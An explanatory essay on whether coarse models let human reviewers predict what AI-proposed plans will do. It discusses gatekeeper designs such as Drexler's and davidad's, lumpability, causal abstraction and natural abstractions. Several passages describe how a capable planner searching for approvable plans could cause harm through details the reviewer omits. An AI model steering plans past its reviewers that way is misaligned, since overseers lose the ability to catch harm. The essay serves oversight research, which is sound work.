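# Whether coarse models can predict the consequences of AI plans

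## What is the reviewer of a plan trying to predict?

In plan review, a reviewer approves or rejects a planner's proposal before anyone carries it out. Building inspectors, hospital boards and research ethics committees all do this. The planner usually knows more than the reviewer, as an engineer understands a bridge better than its inspector does. Reviewers can still do their job because they track only a few quantities and apply rules for how those quantities change. Since about 2022, several researchers have proposed the same arrangement for advanced AI, in which an AI system proposes plans and people review them with the help of other software. Whether this can work depends on how much detail the reviewers can safely ignore.

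### A hospital changes its software

A hospital wants to replace its patient records software. The planner is the vendor's project team, which proposes a date, a training schedule and a configuration with thousands of settings. The reviewer is the hospital's board. The board cares about outcomes, meaning the consequences that would make it regret approving the plan: patient deaths, delayed care and lost money. It cannot read the configuration, so it asks about a few tracked variables, such as the hours of planned downtime and the share of nurses who have been trained, and uses rules of thumb to link them to outcomes (a long enough outage means postponed operations). The tracked variables and rules make up the board's coarse model. A detailed model would add what the vendor knows, down to individual settings. Omitted detail is anything the coarse model leaves out, whether about the plan or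 the world around it.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) made such a change at its hospital in Spokane, Washington, the first of its sites to receive a new records system from Oracle Cerner. When a clinician ordered a blood test or a specialist appointment, the order should have gone to the department that would carry it out. Thousands of orders went instead to a location that nobody had told clinicians about and that they could not readily see. The VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) describes the flaw. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient safety issues with VA Cerner EHR caused harm to veterans* puts the number of undelivered orders at more than 11,000. Clinical reviewers later identified 149 adverse events, of which two involved major harm, 52 moderate harm and 95 minor harm, according to TechTarget's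 *Report Finds Oracle Cerner VA EHR Has Put Patient Safety at Risk*. One order was for the psychiatric follow-up of a homeless patient at risk of suicide, according to Audacy's *Problems continue to plague VA electronic health record rollout, IG says*. Nobody scheduled the appointment, and the patient later contacted a crisis line while holding a razor.

VA OIG reported that the department's health service rated the flaw "very difficult to detect". A board that tracked downtime and training would have had no reason to suspect it.

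### Designs that put a reviewer between the plan and the action

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes separating planning, evaluation and execution. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which the users discard. Critics and evaluators, independent of one another, help people choose. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Much writing on AI risk has instead pictured a single powerful agent that forms a plan internally and acts on it, so nobody else can inspect the plan. Drexler argued that for large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug, merging planning, execution and auditing into one opaque process would gain little.

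Under this scheme, the planner has to produce a plan that other components can act on, so the reviewer has something to examine. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But separating the roles doesn't reduce the gap in knowledge between planner and reviewer. Drexler stresses that a model of any capability may propose, evaluate or execute plans. An evaluator may therefore understand a plan only in outline.

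David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, had by then published a more mathematical design, which took its name and many of its ideas from Drexler. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) separates three activities: learning a model of the world and finding out what people want; planning against that model; and acting in real time. AI systems would draft the world model from scientific data, and people would check it piece by piece, as programmers review one another's code. A learning algorithm would then search for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, that does well in the model. A formal checker would try to prove limits on what the policy could cause in the model, and stakeholders would decide whether to deploy it.

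Two of davidad's working assumptions concern how much the reviewer must represent. The "Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis" is that a model people fully understand can capture enough of the world's critical dynamics, accurately enough. The "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" is that humanity's survival can be made very likely by keeping every feature on some human-understandable list near zero. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that davidad proofread, calls the contents of such a list "coarse preferences" and gives examples such as not raising people's probability of dying and not physically hurting them. Most are prohibitions because the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, not to list everything people value.

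It was less clear how coarse the world model itself would be. Kolly and Segerie expected it to reach down to quantum chemistry, but to use the finest levels only where a situation required them. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* described it as "a very coarse projection of the world". Others in the same discussion doubted that anything short of near-complete detail would be enough.

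The design became a public programme in 2024, when the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took it up with Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only once a machine-checked proof showed that it would stay within agreed limits. The proof would refer to a mathematical model of the "task-relevant aspects" of the real world, and teams of people would audit that model. Dalrymple's sample limit compares two runs of the model under the same unknown conditions, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing:

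P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, and the same person does not if it does nothing) < 1/10,000

The probability is taken over whatever the model treats as uncertain, so the guarantee does not cover harm that arises through something the model leaves out. The guarantee therefore depends on the model including everything "task-relevant". Dalrymple's criteria for early applications make that requirement much easier to meet. A suitable field has settled science, measurable quantities and an existing method of prediction to compare against, and small differences in starting conditions do not swamp the result. The difficulty should come from the number of parts, as in balancing an electricity grid, rather than from a lack of understanding of them.

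ARIA has since narrowed the programme. In November 2025 it dropped the work on training specialised AI systems for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple's reason, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities by default. ARIA then cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. Ammann's revised thesis, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from the abandoned work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes there that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a budget of £59 million for the programme and eight security projects that share £22 million. The programme ends in late 2027.

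The broad world model of 2022 is still mostly a proposal. A co-author of the 2023 explanation later reviewed the plan and named the complete lack of prototypes as the main worry. The current projects will test computer programs, which are easier to model than a hospital because their source code already formally describes much of what they do. Ammann still lists epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics as later targets, but suggests that reviewers in such fields may have to verify a model's consistency instead of its correctness. That would be a large concession for anyone hoping to learn what a plan will do to an economy, since a consistent model can still be wrong.

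### Forecasting, ranking and ruling out

Whether a coarse model suffices depends on what the reviewer is using it for. A forecast of an outcome has to get the number about right. If a hospital's new software would lead to 12 deaths from delayed care in its first year and the board's model predicts 6, the model has failed as a forecast.

A coarse model may still be good enough for ranking plans. Suppose switching the wards over one at a time would cause 12 deaths, and switching them all in one night would cause 15. The board's model predicts 6 and 9. Both predictions are too low by 6, so the board still picks the better plan. Errors that two plans share cancel out in the comparison, but they stop cancelling when the plans differ in the detail the model omits, as when the board is choosing between two vendors and only one has a hidden queue.

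To rule out an outcome, a reviewer needs a conservative bound, which is a limit that holds for every value the omitted detail might take. Suppose the board would refuse any plan that could kill 50 people, and its model shows that no combination of settings could kill more than 40. That ceiling is useless as a forecast and doesn't help the board choose between the two schedules, but it shows that deaths would stay below the board's limit. A bound can be very imprecise, but it has to hold even in rare cases, which a forecast can get wrong and still be useful. ARIA's theory teams are seeking models that provide such bounds. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives their goal as languages that can "soundly over approximate" a domain, which means allowing for everything the real system might do, and possibly more.

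A sufficiently accurate forecast of death tolls can also be used to rank plans and to put a ceiling on each plan's toll. If a model's predictions are never off by more than *e* deaths, it correctly ranks any two plans whose true tolls differ by more than 2*e*, and no plan's true toll is more than *e* above its prediction. But a model can rank plans perfectly, or put a sound ceiling on each of them, and still give no usable estimate of how many people will die.

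The Open Agency Architecture has a component for each job. Stakeholders receive forecasts of where the proposed policy would lead and where the world is heading without it. A "bargaining solver" ranks policies by how well each would serve each stakeholder and selects among them. The formal checker proves bounds, such as Dalrymple's limit of one in 10,000. A model could support that limit even if it predicted the policy's performance very poorly. Some of the disagreement over whether such a world model is feasible probably comes from people having different jobs in mind for it.

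### Caring about one thing and tracking another

A reviewer who cares about few outcomes can sometimes track few variables. Kolly and Segerie relay an example from davidad: someone with no deep understanding of music can be confident that their hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. They only need to track loudness, and can ignore melody, harmony and the choice of instruments. This works because loudness is practically the only way music damages ears.

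Patients in a hospital can die in many ways, so a board that cares only about deaths may still have to track the largest dose an infusion pump will accept, the voltage that reaches a ventilator on backup power, and the file permissions that control who can edit the list of drug allergies. These variables belong in the model only because they lie on a path between the plan and a death. In Spokane, the variable on that path was where an order was sent.

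The variables that lie on the path also change from plan to plan. Kolly and Segerie describe a robot working in a room. If the robot is running a chemistry experiment, the world model must include the laws of chemistry to rule out an explosion. If there is no experiment, the model can generally leave out the microscopic level. A reviewer therefore cannot use one list of variables for every plan. Someone has to work out which variables each plan affects, and the planner is usually best placed to do that. Coarse preferences do not guarantee a coarse model. A short list of things to avoid could be adequate and still require an enormous model to check, so davidad was right to state the two sufficiency hypotheses separately.

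### Does the omitted detail average out?

People who expect coarse models to do well can argue that a plan's details rarely affect the outcome. Many hospitals have installed records software, each with its own settings and mistakes, and death rates have barely changed. In *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals*, Lee, Kuo and Goodwin (2013) studied 708 hospitals and found 30-day mortality 0.182 percent lower after adoption. Replacing one electronic system with another is closer to the Spokane case, and the review *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* cites a study of 17 hospitals that found no link between such a change and deaths or readmissions within 30 days. Of the 54 results in another review, *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, 23 showed a significant fall in mortality, 29 showed no significant effect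 and two showed a significant rise. A board that forecast "no great change in deaths" would have been roughly right on average without examining how the software was configured. It would also have missed the harm in Spokane, which was much too small to change a mortality rate across many hospitals.

This position also reflects a more theoretical hope. davidad thought the best formal descriptions of what people care about might be "shockingly compact", because the world may have natural categories that people and machines would both find. Law is a rough precedent because it draws fairly simple bright lines around what is definitely bad, and davidad credits those lines with much of the historical reduction in bad things.

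Opponents can accept nearly all of this, because their objection is about how the detail gets chosen. Nobody selected the hidden queue for its ability to get past a hospital board. But a capable planner that searches many plans for one the reviewer will approve may well settle on a plan that causes harm through exactly the things the reviewer does not track. The planner need not intend any harm, since the search rewards approval. One commenter on davidad's proposal called it an obvious difficulty that anything clever enough to find a policy that satisfies the theorem also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. If that is right, the hospital studies sample the wrong population, because they show what happens when software settings are left to habit and accident, while the reviewer of a capable planner sees only plans selected by a search.

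## When does a coarse model predict as well as a detailed one?

How a planner chose the details of a plan matters only if those details can change the outcome. If they can't, the reviewer's forecast stays correct whether the details came from habit, accident or a search. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out exact conditions under which the details can't change the outcome, and weaker ones under which a forecast that ignores them is nearly correct.

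### Conditional irrelevance

Economists explain share prices without mentioning electrons, although traders and their computers are made of them. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accounts for this with the idea of conditional irrelevance. An outcome can depend both on the few variables a model tracks and on the many details it omits. The details are conditionally irrelevant if, once the tracked variables are fixed, changing the details in ways compatible with those values makes no further difference to the outcome.

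One of Woodward's examples is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. Colour affects whether it pecks, because replacing a scarlet target with a blue one stops the pecking. But switching from scarlet to crimson changes nothing, so "red or not red" predicts the pecking as well as the exact shade does. This holds only if every shade of red makes the pigeon peck.

Conditional irrelevance is always relative to a particular outcome. Once we know how loud a piece of music is, its other features are irrelevant to whether it damages someone's hearing, but not to whether they enjoy it. In *What is Abstraction?*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth likewise starts from the questions a model has to answer, and suggests that large families of questions require roughly the same information.

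Woodward concedes that complete irrelevance may be uncommon and offers weaker versions. The detail might be irrelevant for almost all of its possible values, or for all values within a large range that includes the most likely ones. The arrangement of molecules in a gas is close to completely irrelevant, because at a given temperature, pressure and volume, all but a vanishingly small set of arrangements produce the same large-scale behaviour. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who pointed out that without this separation between large and small scales, anyone modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks.

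That separation is a fact about the physical world, and it need not hold elsewhere. Woodward thinks it plausible that the workings of the brain affect behaviour even when all psychological variables are held fixed. A purely psychological model would then miss some influences on behaviour. In Spokane, the destination of an order mattered even after the board had fixed downtime and training. For a gas, a prediction that holds for "almost all" arrangements of the molecules is good enough, partly because nobody chooses the arrangement.

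### Which states can a model merge?

For systems that change step by step, there is an exact test. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, which depend only on its current state and not on how it got there. A coarse model of such a system merges several detailed states into one. In the textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition under which the merged system is still a Markov chain wherever it starts. They called it lumpability: all the detailed states merged into one coarse state must have the same total probability of moving to each other coarse state. In symbols, for any two detailed states *s* and *s′* in the same coarse state, and for every other coarse state B:

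sum of P(*s* → *t*) over all *t* in B = sum of P(*s′* → *t*) over all *t* in B

A coarse model predicts as well as a detailed one when all the detailed states merged into one coarse state have the same total chance of moving to each other coarse state. Suppose a contractor uses either an old laptop or a new one, and the reviewer's model merges these into "working, no breach". Each week, a contractor on the old laptop has an 89% chance of keeping it, a 10% chance of switching to the new one and a 1% chance of suffering a breach. On the new laptop, the chances are 60% of keeping it, 39% of switching back and 1% of a breach. The chance of switching depends on the laptop, but the chance of a breach is 1% on both, so a coarse model that contains only that number predicts breaches exactly as well as the detailed one, over any number of weeks.

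### The saved login

Now suppose the reviewer tracks whether a contractor's account has administrator access, because an intruder with such access could take over the network. The coarse state "contractor has no administrator access" merges two kinds of machine. The probability of a breach is 1% on most machines, where no administrator's login is saved, but 60% on the few where an administrator once logged in and left the login saved where an intruder can find it. (The figures are invented.) Because these probabilities differ, the merged state fails the test for lumpability.

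The reviewer may never notice. Suppose that 2% of past plans put the contractor on a machine with a saved login. The average risk was then:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60% = 0.98% + 1.20% = 2.18%

Out of 1,000 such plans, 980 used machines without a saved login and led to about 10 breaches, while 20 used machines with a saved login and led to 12. A reviewer who keeps good records but knows nothing about saved logins will forecast a 2.18% risk per plan, or about 22 breaches in total, which is about how many occur. The forecast is correct on average, even though 2% of the plans led to more than half the breaches.

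A new plan then puts the contractor on a machine with a saved login. The coarse description is the same as before, so the forecast is still 2.18%. The actual risk is 60%, about 27 times as high. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

The average risk depends on how often plans use these machines. If a share *q* of plans use them, the average risk is 1% + 59% × *q*, or 6.9% when a tenth of plans do and 30.5% when half do. An office move could raise the share without anyone intending harm, and a planner searching for plans that pass review could raise it much further.

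The merged state's predictions also become inaccurate over time. Suppose the risks are monthly and each contractor stays on the same machine. After a month, most of the machines with saved logins have had a breach, so only 0.8% of the machines without a breach have saved logins. The average risk for the remaining contractors in the second month is therefore about 1.5%, but the coarse model still predicts 2.18%. Correcting this would require tracking how long each contractor had gone without a breach. The detailed system doesn't require that history, because the machine's current state determines the risk.

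Refining the model solves both problems. If the reviewer also tracks whether the machine has a saved login, the coarse state splits into two, each with a single risk. But someone first has to realise that saved logins matter.

### From predicting to acting

A plan proposes a change, so the reviewer needs to know what that change would cause, which past patterns may not reveal. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) set out when a detailed and a coarse causal model of the same system agree about the effects of actions. They call this relation an exact transformation.

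Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the requirement as two routes that must end at the same place. One route is to carry out the action in the detailed model and then summarise the result. The other is to summarise the action and then carry it out in the coarse model. For every action on an agreed list:

summary of (result of the action in the detailed model) = result of (summary of the action) in the coarse model

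Where chance is involved, each result is a probability distribution, and the two distributions must be identical.

Beckers and Halpern give the example of a referendum with 99 voters, in which the campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and each advertisement affects everyone in a group in the same way. A coarse model can replace the 99 individual votes with a total for each group, and the final count with a record of which side won. It correctly predicts the effect of running an advertisement, but only because advertisements are the only actions considered. If a campaigner could also persuade only voter number 3, the coarse model would have no corresponding action.

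Rubenstein and colleagues stress the same limit in their own examples, where a longer list of actions would break the agreement between the two models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that with a shorter list, the two models have to match in fewer cases, so the connection between them is weaker. A coarse model can therefore pass the test for every kind of plan proposed so far and still fail for the next kind.

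Another reason Beckers and Halpern think exact transformation is too permissive is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between two models. In the saved login example, a coarse model with a breach risk of 2.18% exactly matches the detailed model's overall breach rate as long as exactly 2% of machines have a saved login. Beckers and Halpern propose a series of stricter definitions that rule out such coincidences. They expect the strictest, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It requires each coarse variable to summarise its own separate cluster of detailed variables, as each group's total summarises 33 votes. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of coarse models that meet the next strictest definition without having separate clusters.

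### Lowering cholesterol in two ways

An action that looks like a single thing in the coarse model may be several different things in the detailed one. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their hypothetical case, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. They give the following risks:

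| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In an imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. The overall risk of heart disease is about 48%, and the risk among people with medium total cholesterol is about 61%. A doctor proposes to bring everyone's total cholesterol to medium. If the treatment produces high HDL and low LDL, the risk falls from 48% to 10%. If it produces low HDL and high LDL, the risk rises to 80%. Both treatments fit the same coarse description of the plan, and the 61% in the medical records is wrong for either one.

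A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. It would have to use a particular drug or diet, and its result would be correct for that treatment, but the data would not show that another way of reaching the same total could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that it would be more honest to give the whole range of possible effects, to weight the possible treatments by how likely they are, or to admit that the effect is unknown.

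Rubenstein and colleagues present the cholesterol example as a historical episode in which trials of different diets gave contradictory results because researchers treated total cholesterol as a cause in its own right. The logical point would hold even if HDL turned out not to protect the heart.

Spirtes and Scheines also change the numbers so that total cholesterol works as a coarse variable. Medium total cholesterol now carries a 30% risk of heart disease whether HDL or LDL is high, so a doctor interested only in heart disease can ignore the difference. But HDL also causes another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. The doctor's plan therefore has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on the other disease depends on whether HDL is high. A reviewer who added that disease to the list of outcomes would have to track HDL.

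### Which way of carrying out the plan is likely?

Few coarse models are exact, so it helps to measure how far wrong they can be. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures the gap between the coarse model's prediction and the detailed model's prediction after it is translated into coarse terms. Its main example is a climate model that replaces a grid of wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific with one variable for wind and one for temperature. The simplified model can identify El Niño, the periodic warming of that ocean, but its predictions are only roughly right.

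A cautious modeller can judge a coarse model by the largest gap between its prediction and the detailed model's across all the ways of carrying out an action. Beckers and colleagues think this is often too pessimistic. A room could in principle average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest freezing, but nobody setting the temperature plans for this, because the heater's fan spreads warm air around the room. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller use the average gap, weighting each way of carrying out the action by its probability.

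The choice matters a lot in the saved-login example. The forecast of 2.18% is 1.18 percentage points too high for a machine without a saved login and 57.82 points too low for a machine with one. The largest error is about 58 points, but the average error is only 2.3 points because just 2% of plans use the riskier machines. An average is reasonable for the heater because the fan is known to make strange temperature patterns unlikely. To rely on an average, a plan's reviewer would need a comparable reason to believe that the planner will keep choosing machines as it did before.

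### Small errors over a long plan

A coarse model that is nearly right about each step of a plan can still be badly wrong about where the plan ends up. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns to choose actions by trial and error, have studied how quickly this happens. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare a true system with an imperfect model of it. Suppose that at each step the model misplaces at most a fraction *d* of the probability, meaning that it assigns that much to the wrong next states. After *t* steps, the true and predicted distributions still overlap by at least (1 − *d*)^*t*, so the model has misplaced at most:

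1 − (1 − *d*)^*t*

| Error per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at most 9.6% | at most 63.4% |
| 0.1% | at most 1.0% | at most 9.5% |

To guarantee an error below 5% at the end of a 100-step plan, the reviewer would need a model that misplaces at most about 0.05% of the probability at each step. Few models of hospitals or economies could meet that standard.

These are upper limits on the error, but some systems do reach them. Lobel and Parr give a simple example, which can be pictured as a machine that never breaks down and a model that gives it a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at every step. After 100 steps, the model predicts a 63.4% chance that the machine has failed, while the true chance is zero. The error builds up because it is always in the same direction and nothing in the system corrects it.

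Lobel and Parr's result improves on a much looser bound from the early 2000s. Suppose each step of a plan earns between 0 and 1 point, and later steps count for slightly less, so that a perfect plan is worth 100 points. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability per step, its estimate of a plan's value could be off by up to 99 points under the old bound, which is almost no guarantee. The new bound reduces this to about 50. The old bound is looser because it counts a full 1% as newly misplaced at every step, even though some of the probability has already been misplaced.

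Both bounds assume that the model and the true system have the same states, but a coarse model merges states. The reasoning still applies if the error per step is small in every merged state, not just on average. For the saved login, the error to put into the formula is therefore 58%, however rare the machines are.

A model learned from past plans also becomes less reliable as new plans depart from them. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the bound with two parts. The first is for the model's error on the kind of behaviour that supplied its data, and the second grows with the difference between that behaviour and the behaviour being evaluated. The same model can therefore predict the results of an inventive plan less accurately than those of a routine one.

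In some systems, errors don't accumulate. Someone who opens a window in a heated room can predict the temperature it will settle at without tracing how the air moves. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple class of systems that always settle down. In these systems, a model that contains only the final values correctly predicts what will happen if someone permanently holds one variable at a new level. A reviewer can therefore be more confident about a long plan when something keeps pulling the tracked variables back towards a stable level, as a thermostat does, than when nothing reverses a change, as with a stolen password.

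### Can the planner always fill in the details?

Planners, like reviewers, use coarse models, because sketching a plan and filling it in is often quicker than working out every step from the beginning. In one common method, planning software ignores some of the conditions that an action requires, such as having the key before opening the door. It finds a plan for this easier problem, then restores the missing conditions and adds steps to satisfy them.

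Planning with a coarse model first works best when the problem has the downward refinement property, which means that if any detailed solution exists, every coarse solution can be filled in to make one. The planner then never has to abandon a coarse plan and start again. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, say that planning problems seldom meet this strong requirement in practice. In their experiments with two planning programs, starting with a coarse plan helped only when the software could fill in most of its coarse plans. Otherwise, it sometimes slowed the search.

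Bacchus and Yang model the problem as a family tree. Each sketch has several possible versions at the next level of detail, each of those has several more, and every version has the same probability of being workable. Suppose there are three versions at each level. If each has a 50% chance of being workable, a workable sketch has about a 23% chance of leading to a dead end within five levels. If each has a 30% chance, the figure is about 75%. When the average number of workable versions per sketch is below one, as it is in the 30% case, a dead end becomes almost certain with enough levels.

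A reviewer may approve a sketch of a plan that nobody can carry out as described. The planner will then have to change the plan, but the reviewer's forecast was for the original.

A simplified model is more dependable for showing that a goal can't be reached than for showing that it can. If a simplified problem differs from the real one only by leaving out some conditions, every real solution also solves the simplified problem, so a goal that can't be reached in the simplified problem can't be reached in reality. A reviewer could use this to rule out a harm. If a model includes every possible kind of move and treats every saved password as working everywhere, and an intruder still can't reach the payroll system, then the intruder can't reach it with the real passwords.

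### The robot and the spatula

*Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2015) shows how a sensible coarse model can produce a plan that fails. In its example, a robot has to empty a dishwasher using a model that records each dish's position on a three-dimensional grid and allows for errors in the robot's sensors and movements. The model leaves out the shapes of the dishes, the racks and the robot's arm. Its best plan may require the robot to pick up a plate when a spatula is blocking every path the arm could take. Better cameras and motors would not help, because the model cannot represent an obstruction.

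Adding a probability that picking up a plate will fail still requires someone to examine the shapes and positions that the model omits, because the right probability depends on them. The model could instead allow for every possible result. It would then be safe to rely on, but it would rule out almost nothing. Since it leaves out how the arm moves, it would have to allow for broken dishes scattered around the kitchen every time the robot reached for something.

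Srivastava and colleagues also describe how leaving out one fact can make a model's predictions depend on earlier actions. Suppose a robot moves blocks, and its model does not record whether it is holding one. The action "place the block on the table" then has an effect only if the robot picked the block up earlier. The current coarse state therefore does not determine what happens next, the same problem as in the second month of the saved-login example.

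Sometimes an omission merely leaves the robot a choice. If the model does not specify whether the robot approaches a block from the left or the right, the robot can pick the side that works better. Computer scientists call this angelic nondeterminism, because whoever makes the choice is on the planner's side. In demonic nondeterminism, the environment makes the choice, and the plan has to work whatever happens. The distinction matters in plan review because the planner usually decides whatever the coarse plan leaves open. A plan is feasible if at least one way of filling it in works, but to be sure that it is safe, a reviewer needs every way of filling it in to be safe, or a good reason to trust the planner's choice.

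Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in planning problems without chance, a model can leave out a fact if no action's effects depend on it. Each action will still have a single definite result that depends only on the current coarse state. The rule lets a model leave out the colour of a contractor's laptop but not whether the laptop has a saved login, because logging in as an administrator works only on a machine that has one. The rule is easy to apply to a robot whose programmers have listed what every action requires, but a hospital board has no such list for its new software.

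## Do natural abstractions make most detail irrelevant?

A hospital board cannot list everything its new software depends on, so it would help to have a general reason to expect that most of those things don't matter. John Wentworth has been developing one since about 2020, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that noise scrambles most of the detail in a physical system before it can affect anything far away. If only a little information survives, a forecaster can ignore the rest.

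### Short summaries and shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis has two parts. The first is that a summary much smaller than a system is usually enough to predict the system's effects at a distance. For example, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but not how each hair on the cat's coat is moving. The second is that people, animals and AI systems that learn from the same world will mostly end up with the same summaries.

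A reviewer's forecasts depend on the claim about the world. If that claim holds for hospitals, a board can hope to find a few tracked variables that predict deaths. The claim about minds matters because planner and reviewer have to mean the same thing by a variable. A vendor might report that 95% of nurses "have been trained", counting everyone who opened the training video, while the board takes this to mean nurses who can use the software. Even if the two sides agree on a definition, the variable may not predict deaths.

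Decent evidence suggests that minds often share concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already narrowed down what it might mean. Neural networks also develop internal features that people recognise, and engineers have merged separately trained networks into one that works. But people sometimes use very different concepts for the same task. Some traditional Pacific navigators track a voyage by picturing how a third island moves against the stars. Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although sometimes it didn't exist.

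### A game of Telephone

Wentworth's main mathematical argument for the claim about the world is his 2021 Telephone Theorem, named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line.

Suppose someone wants to work out how hot a toaster is from the air across the kitchen, and that the toaster is surrounded by a series of imaginary boundaries, each larger than the last. Physical effects travel through neighbouring places, so any information about the toaster that reaches the far side of the room must cross every boundary. M₀ is the state of the toaster, and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are the states of the air at successive boundaries. Each boundary is like a player in the game of telephone. The boundaries can also be moments in time, since the state of a closed box today can affect its state next week only through its state tomorrow.

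A player who hears a garbled message has no other source from which to repair it. The information that each layer carries about the toaster can therefore fall or stay the same, but never rise:

I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A quantity that never rises and never drops below zero has to level off. Once it has, each layer passes on almost everything it received about the toaster. Someone who examines one layer and someone who examines the next will then reach almost the same conclusion, and in the limit:

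P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

Any information that survives a very long chain must therefore be carried by a quantity that has the same value whether it is computed from one layer or the next. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. In the party game, the number of syllables in the message might be such a quantity, if the players garble the words but keep the syllable count.

Everything else disappears, even if each step loses very little. Suppose the message is just "yes" or "no", and each player has a 1% chance of passing on the opposite:

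| Number of players | Chance that the last one has the right answer | Information left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 10 | 91% | 0.56 bits |
| 100 | 57% | 0.01 bits |

After 100 players, the answer is hardly better than a coin toss.

A box of gas shows why this is encouraging for coarse models. The positions and speeds of the molecules change chaotically with every collision, so measurements of them soon become useless for prediction. But the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone predicting the gas's behavior far ahead can use these three quantities, or equivalently its temperature, density and pressure, and ignore a huge number of molecular details.

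Information can also survive in a way that Wentworth calls "the big loophole". Take a piece of string, cut two new pieces to match its length, and throw away the original. Then cut two copies of each new piece, throw away the pieces you copied, and carry on. Every copy is slightly wrong, so no single piece preserves the original length. The errors partly cancel, though, and the average length of all the pieces changes less and less from one round to the next. If a typical copying error is 1 mm, the average after *n* rounds typically differs from the original length by:

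√(1 − 1/2ⁿ) mm

The typical error is 0.71 mm after one round and 0.97 mm after four, and it never exceeds 1 mm. With only one copy per round, the typical error after *n* rounds would be √*n* mm, which reaches 10 mm after 100 rounds. Making many copies lets information last even though each copy is unreliable.

### Passwords and genes

The gas has only three quantities worth tracking because nothing protects the rest from noise. People have put a lot of effort into protecting certain other details. Suppose each player in the yes-or-no game hears the answer three times, with a separate 1% chance of error each time, and goes with the majority. Each player's chance of error falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the hundredth player has the right answer 97% of the time. With seven repetitions, that rises to 99.997%. Computer storage similarly uses spare bits to detect and correct errors.

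A stored password can therefore still matter after a long chain of events. A password of twelve random keyboard characters contains about 79 bits. It can sit on a drive for ten years, pass through several backups, and open an account on another continent. A shorter summary would not work, because the login fails if one character is wrong. Genes are similar. Enzymes correct most of the mistakes cells make when copying DNA, so a sequence can persist for many generations, and a change to one letter of one gene is enough to cause sickle-cell disease.

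The Telephone Theorem separates protected detail from unprotected detail, which is different from separating large things from small ones. In a box of gas, the protected detail comes to three numbers. In a hospital, it includes everything stored on the computers, and a single one-terabyte drive holds eight trillion bits, nearly all of which will be the same next month. The fault in Spokane lasted in the same way because software repeats a wrong instruction exactly, day after day. Most stored bits have no effect on any patient, but a holiday photograph is preserved as exactly as a password, so a board can't use the theorem to tell which bits matter.

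Wentworth can accept all this without giving up the idea of natural abstractions, and has offered the DNA sequence shared by a kind of tree as an example of one that is too large for a human brain to hold. People can still refer to such a sequence and reason about it without knowing its contents.

A reviewer can do the same with a password. To forecast a breach, the board only needs to know whether an intruder has the password, which is a single yes-or-no variable. Once the board knows that, the password's 79 bits are irrelevant to the forecast. This is a good reply, and it suggests that fairly small models might be possible even in a world full of protected detail. But this small model came from understanding how logins work, and someone who had never heard of passwords could not have found it by asking which information lasts.

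### What the critics said

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out a full proof of the Telephone Theorem and argued that it supports much less than many readers assumed. They agreed that the world has good short summaries, but thought the evidence for this came from intuition and examples rather than the mathematics.
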